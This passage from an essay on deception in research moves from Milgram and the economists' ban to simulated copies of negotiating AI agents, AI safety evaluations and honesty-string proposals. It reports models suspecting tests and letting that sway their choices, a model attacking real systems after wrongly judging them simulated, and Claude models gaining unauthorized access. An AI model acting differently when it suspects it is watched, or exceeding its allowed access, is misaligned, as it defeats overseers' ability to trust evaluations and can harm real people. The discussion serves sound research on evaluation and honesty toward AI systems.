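A kind predictor might then want to thank the copy for a pleasant negotiation and let it end content. Milgram did something similar in a version of his experiment that he never published, in which subjects brought a friend or relative to play the learner. Russell reports that after one man had obeyed to the end, Milgram suggested telling the man's friend that the man had known all along the shocks weren't real. This may have saved a friendship, but it deceived the friend. A comforting lie to the copy would also be a second deception, and the prediction doesn't require it.

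A better debriefing would make the truth less frightening and more useful. If the predictor saved the copy for a later restart, it would not have to announce a deletion. It could give the copy time to ask questions, withdraw the price, and leave a message that someone outside the buyer's company would read. It could also begin by telling the copy that it has withheld something about the negotiation, that the information may be upsetting, and that the copy may choose not to hear it.

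## What repeated deception does to trust

Experimental economists object to deception mainly because a debriefed human subject remembers the lie the next time she enters a laboratory and may tell her friends about it. They worry less about the subject than about the researchers who will need her trust later.

### The economists' ban

Economists usually pay subjects according to the choices they make, which gives them a reason to choose carefully. This works only if the subjects believe the instructions. A subject who suspects that the other player is a computer responds to her own theory of the experiment, and the economist no longer knows what he is measuring.

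Laboratories often recruit from a shared list of volunteers. In *To deceive or not to deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) therefore treat the volunteers' trust as a public good that every researcher uses and any researcher can damage. A researcher who deceives subjects gets the result, but most of the harm falls on colleagues who later work with warier subjects. The psychologist Herbert Kelman similarly warned in 1967 that "the more research we do, the more difficult and questionable it becomes".

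The ban is largely informal. According to *Experimental Economics’ Inconsistent Ban* (2015), economics journals almost never publish papers that use explicit deception, and research that requires it almost never gets funding. Collins (2025), in *The AI that wasn’t*, adds that some journals reject such papers without sending them to reviewers.

This argument counts against any lie that makes volunteers suspicious, even a harmless one. It gives no reason to avoid a cruel lie that nobody discovers, because it doesn't depend on whether a lie wrongs the person who hears it.

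### Whether deceived subjects behave differently

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the economist Andreas Ortmann largely side with the economists. In *Deception in Experiments*, they examine three replies from psychologists: that deception has become less common, that subjects don't resent it, and that suspicion hardly affects results. A fourth reply, that some important questions can't be studied without deception, doesn't depend on how deception affects trust.

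Deception has become less common in social psychology, but researchers still use it often. In one leading journal, the share of articles using it fell from 73 percent in 1978 to about 30 percent in 1989, then settled between a third and two-fifths. In another, 63 of the 117 studies published in 2002 used it. The evidence on resentment is mixed. In one conformity experiment, deceived subjects felt more depressed, hostile and anxious than the others, but they didn't avoid later research.

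Hertwig and Ortmann found 14 studies of conformity that compared subjects who had suspected a trick with those who hadn't. The suspicious subjects went along with the group less often in ten of the studies and more often in none. The differences were medium to large, but suspicion may not have caused them. Experimenters typically asked about suspicion only afterwards, and independent-minded people may be more likely both to suspect a trick and to resist a group.

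Hertwig and Ortmann also describe a mock jury study in which one of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the other five said they had doubted it was real, and two looked for hidden observers even while helping. The only one who helped at once had never taken a psychology course. The experimenters thought the suspicion came mainly from coursework, so people may learn to expect lies without having been deceived themselves.

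Jamison and her colleagues tested the economists' fear with 261 people at Berkeley, most of them students. In the first session, one player received $20 and decided how much to send to a partner. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the partner decided how much to return. For 132 subjects, the partner was a real person. The other 129 also believed they had a human partner, but they were playing against a program that imitated how people had played in earlier sessions. The experimenters revealed the deception to them while they waited for their money.

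A few weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to what looked like an unrelated study. Fifty-one percent of the deceived subjects came back, compared with 58 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deceived women were much less likely to return than other women (43 percent compared with 66 percent), while deceived men were somewhat more likely to return than other men.

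The subjects who returned played three more games. Those who had been deceived kept about as much as the others did of a $20 gift they could share with a stranger, and defected about as often in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But 14 percent of them chose inconsistently in a series of gambles, compared with 3 percent of the others, perhaps because they no longer took the research seriously. After Jamison and colleagues corrected for making many comparisons, only the differences between deceived and undeceived women remained significant, and the difference in gambling was only weakly so.

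Later studies have found even less effect on behavior. Rahwan and colleagues report that a replication of the Berkeley experiment lost only 8 percent of its subjects between sessions and found no differences in behavior. In their own two experiments, 927 online workers flipped coins and 1,209 rolled dice, and could earn more by lying about the results. A false account of the study's purpose didn't affect how much they cheated. Telling some workers that the study was about "Juggling Clowns" made them more suspicious but no more or less honest. Workers who had experienced deception in earlier studies were also more suspicious, but they behaved like the others.

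The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a study in which Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) had more than 600 people play games about dividing money, without deceiving any of them. Past deception didn't predict who would be suspicious, and suspicious people played much like the rest. *Much Ado About Deception* (Barrera and Simpson, 2012) found that neither direct experience of deception nor indirect exposure to it significantly affected the validity of the results.

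The economists' ban therefore seems stricter than the evidence requires, at least for simple games with a few dollars at stake. But people who resent deception may stop volunteering, and studies that test only the remaining volunteers will miss them. Even Hertwig doesn't want to ban deception, according to Science News' *Lies, damned lies and psychology experiments*.

### Copies that warn nobody

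The buyer could welcome the economists' argument, because it implies that deceiving 10,000 copies does less damage than deceiving one student. The predictor starts each copy from the same saved state, so the ten-thousandth is as trusting as the first. A sealed copy also never takes part in another experiment and cannot complain to other agents.

But the originals can still learn that buyers do this. Sellers might notice that certain buyers offer $61,000 only to sellers who will accept it, or an employee might reveal the practice. The developers of the sellers' agents would then add a warning to the agents' instructions, or the agents would read about the practice. Every new copy would then inherit its original's suspicion, even though no earlier copy had reported the deception.

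The mostly reassuring results with human subjects may not apply here. A student who suspects a trick in a laboratory gains little by acting on it, while the seller's agent should refuse $61,000 if it thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that it is a copy. The agent will still accept a higher offer. If *s* is the chance that it is a copy, and the original gets $80,000 whenever its copy refuses, the lowest offer that an agent with a reservation price of $60,000 should accept is

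$60,000 + $20,000 × *s*.

Each additional percentage point of suspicion therefore adds $200 to the price.

If no buyers ran simulations, a buyer who values the good at $75,000 could get it for just over $60,000 from a seller with the lower reservation price. Now suppose she never simulates anyone, but other buyers run one copy of the seller's agent for every real negotiation, and the sellers' agents know this but can't tell the buyers apart. An agent should then think it equally likely that it is a copy or the original, and the honest buyer has to offer $70,000. If the others run four copies for every real negotiation, she has to offer $76,000, which is more than the good is worth to her, so the sale fails even though both sides would have gained from it.

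The agents' trust is a public good, like the human subjects' trust that the economists describe. A buyer who runs a simulation keeps the profit from it but suffers only part of the harm from the suspicion it creates, because honest buyers deal with the same agents. Human subjects might overestimate how often researchers lie, but the agents' suspicion would be accurate, because each run deceives another agent.

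The buyer can correctly reply that a single run makes nobody more suspicious if nobody finds out. But subjects often learn of a deception from the debriefing, as Collins points out, so researchers who disclose a deception lose trust they would have kept by hiding it. The economists' argument therefore gives the buyer a reason to deceive less often, but also a reason not to tell the seller if she deceives anyway.

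### Models that expect a test

AI developers already deceive copies of a model to predict what the original will do. They place a model in an invented situation, such as one where it seems to have a chance to escape human control, and use its behavior to judge how the same model will act when people rely on it. The tested and released models are copies of each other in much the same sense as the seller's agent and its simulation.

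These tests have a very different purpose from the buyer's. They come much closer to meeting the social value requirement, because a model with dangerous tendencies could harm a great many people, and developers and government institutes often publish what they find. A developer that dislikes the results may still retrain the model or decide not to release it, but a model that behaves well has much less to lose, as in the tests of landlords.

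The tests do worse on consent and debriefing, because developers usually offer the model neither. Models that run experiments on other models sometimes do more. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked five models to design such experiments, some of which involved rigged tasks or false promises. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a message telling the subject about the experiment and thanking it in 15 percent of cases. When the task was impossible, it gave the subject a way to leave in 29 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for GPT-5.5 and 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody had asked for these protections, and some of the debriefing messages would not have reached the subject under the experiment's default settings.

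*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that pre-release tests indicate several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Tests that use invented situations have an additional problem, because models now often suspect they are being tested.

A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, drawn from the model's internal activity during audits. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly says how the suspicion changed the model's behavior, so readers can't tell how far to trust the audits.

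A model normally has no memory of earlier tests, so its suspicion must come from its training or from something in the situation that looks artificial. If it comes from training, testers have used up some of the trust they depend on, even though the tested copies never communicated with later ones. But the rise to 43 percent doesn't show that the suspicion comes from training, because a more capable model would also be better at noticing an unconvincing story.

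Too much suspicion can be as dangerous as too little, as the jurors' doubts about a real seizure suggest. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that had tried to attack real people's systems during a test, and finds that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Evaluators can also mislead a model by accident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly connected them to the open internet.

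### Promising to be honest with AI

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, makes an argument much like the economists'. A company might one day want to offer an AI a deal, such as payment for evidence that its goals differ from what the company intended. An AI that expects an endless series of invented situations would have good reason to think the payment was invented too. Both sides could then miss out on a deal that would have benefited them.

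Finnveden proposes that companies make three promises. They would not lie to AIs about deals of this kind or stage false ones. They would choose a string of characters, the "honesty string", and always tell the truth when it is present. They would also compensate AIs that were harmed because they helped people, especially if someone had deceived those AIs.

Under these promises, companies could still train models on false information about weapons, mislead them about security measures, and test whether they would seize power if they seemed to have the chance. Finnveden thinks companies could get most of the benefit of these lies without strictly deceiving the AIs, by telling them that some of what they have seen on these subjects is false without saying which parts. This is close to Um's disjunctive informing. Finnveden also suggests that companies tell some copies of a model about the deception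 and let them object or negotiate.

Finnveden judges past experiments by the first promise. In one, researchers put a model in a situation much like an offer of a deal and did nothing for it even when it confessed. He recommends against repeating this. In another, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal for revealing its disagreement with its training, and kept the main commitments. But Claude had also read false statements about how Anthropic trained it. Next time, Finnveden would tell the model that some of what it has read may be untrue but that the researchers will keep these particular promises.

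Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the proposals into rules for an imaginary company. The company would not intentionally deceive an AI in text between two "honesty tags". Only designated staff could use the tags, filters would remove them from everyone else's messages, and an officer would review each use and report publicly every quarter.

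The draft allows false statements between the tags in two cases. They may appear in a model's pretraining data, since people will discuss the tags online. The company may also use them to test a model that must withstand any possible input, but it must first train the model not to rely on the tags. The company could still use invented scenarios without the tags, but it would not make a false offer of cooperation to a version of the model that didn't know about the policy.

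Under Forethought's draft, the company would state that it intends to make up for harms, particularly to AIs it had deceived, but Forethought considers firm commitments premature. The company would keep the models it had released, along with the prompts and context of those it had deceived, so that it could compensate them later.

Both proposals have difficulties. Finnveden couldn't find a precise rule for which invented situations are too similar to a real deal. Forethought warns that a model that always has the policy in mind might mention it to customers and recognize tests more easily. Such a model also couldn't take part in experiments that require it to believe it is human. Compensation has limits too. No company could repay an AI for giving up a good chance of taking over the world, and it isn't clear whether to compensate the model or the particular copy that heard the lie.

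The most serious difficulty is that the company controls almost everything the model sees, including any evidence that the company is honest. Both proposals rely partly on public commitments. People would discuss these online, later models would learn from the discussions, and a capable model might realize that so much varied material would be hard to fake. This hope seems reasonable, but it depends on the company keeping its promises for years.

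Neither policy would protect the seller's copy from the buyer, because both concern what an AI's developer and its partners say. Under both, models should know that outside users may lie. Compensation would also defeat the first buyer's purpose, because making up the principal's loss would cost her everything she had gained.

A marketplace could adapt the tags for bargaining by attaching one to every real negotiation and never to a simulated one. A seller's agent that saw the tag would know it was the original and could safely accept $61,000 from an honest buyer, while one that saw no tag would know it was a copy and refuse. This would end the suspicion and most of the profit from simulating, as long as sellers' agents ran only on the marketplace's computers. Otherwise, a buyer with the agent's code could run it on her own machine and add the tag herself.
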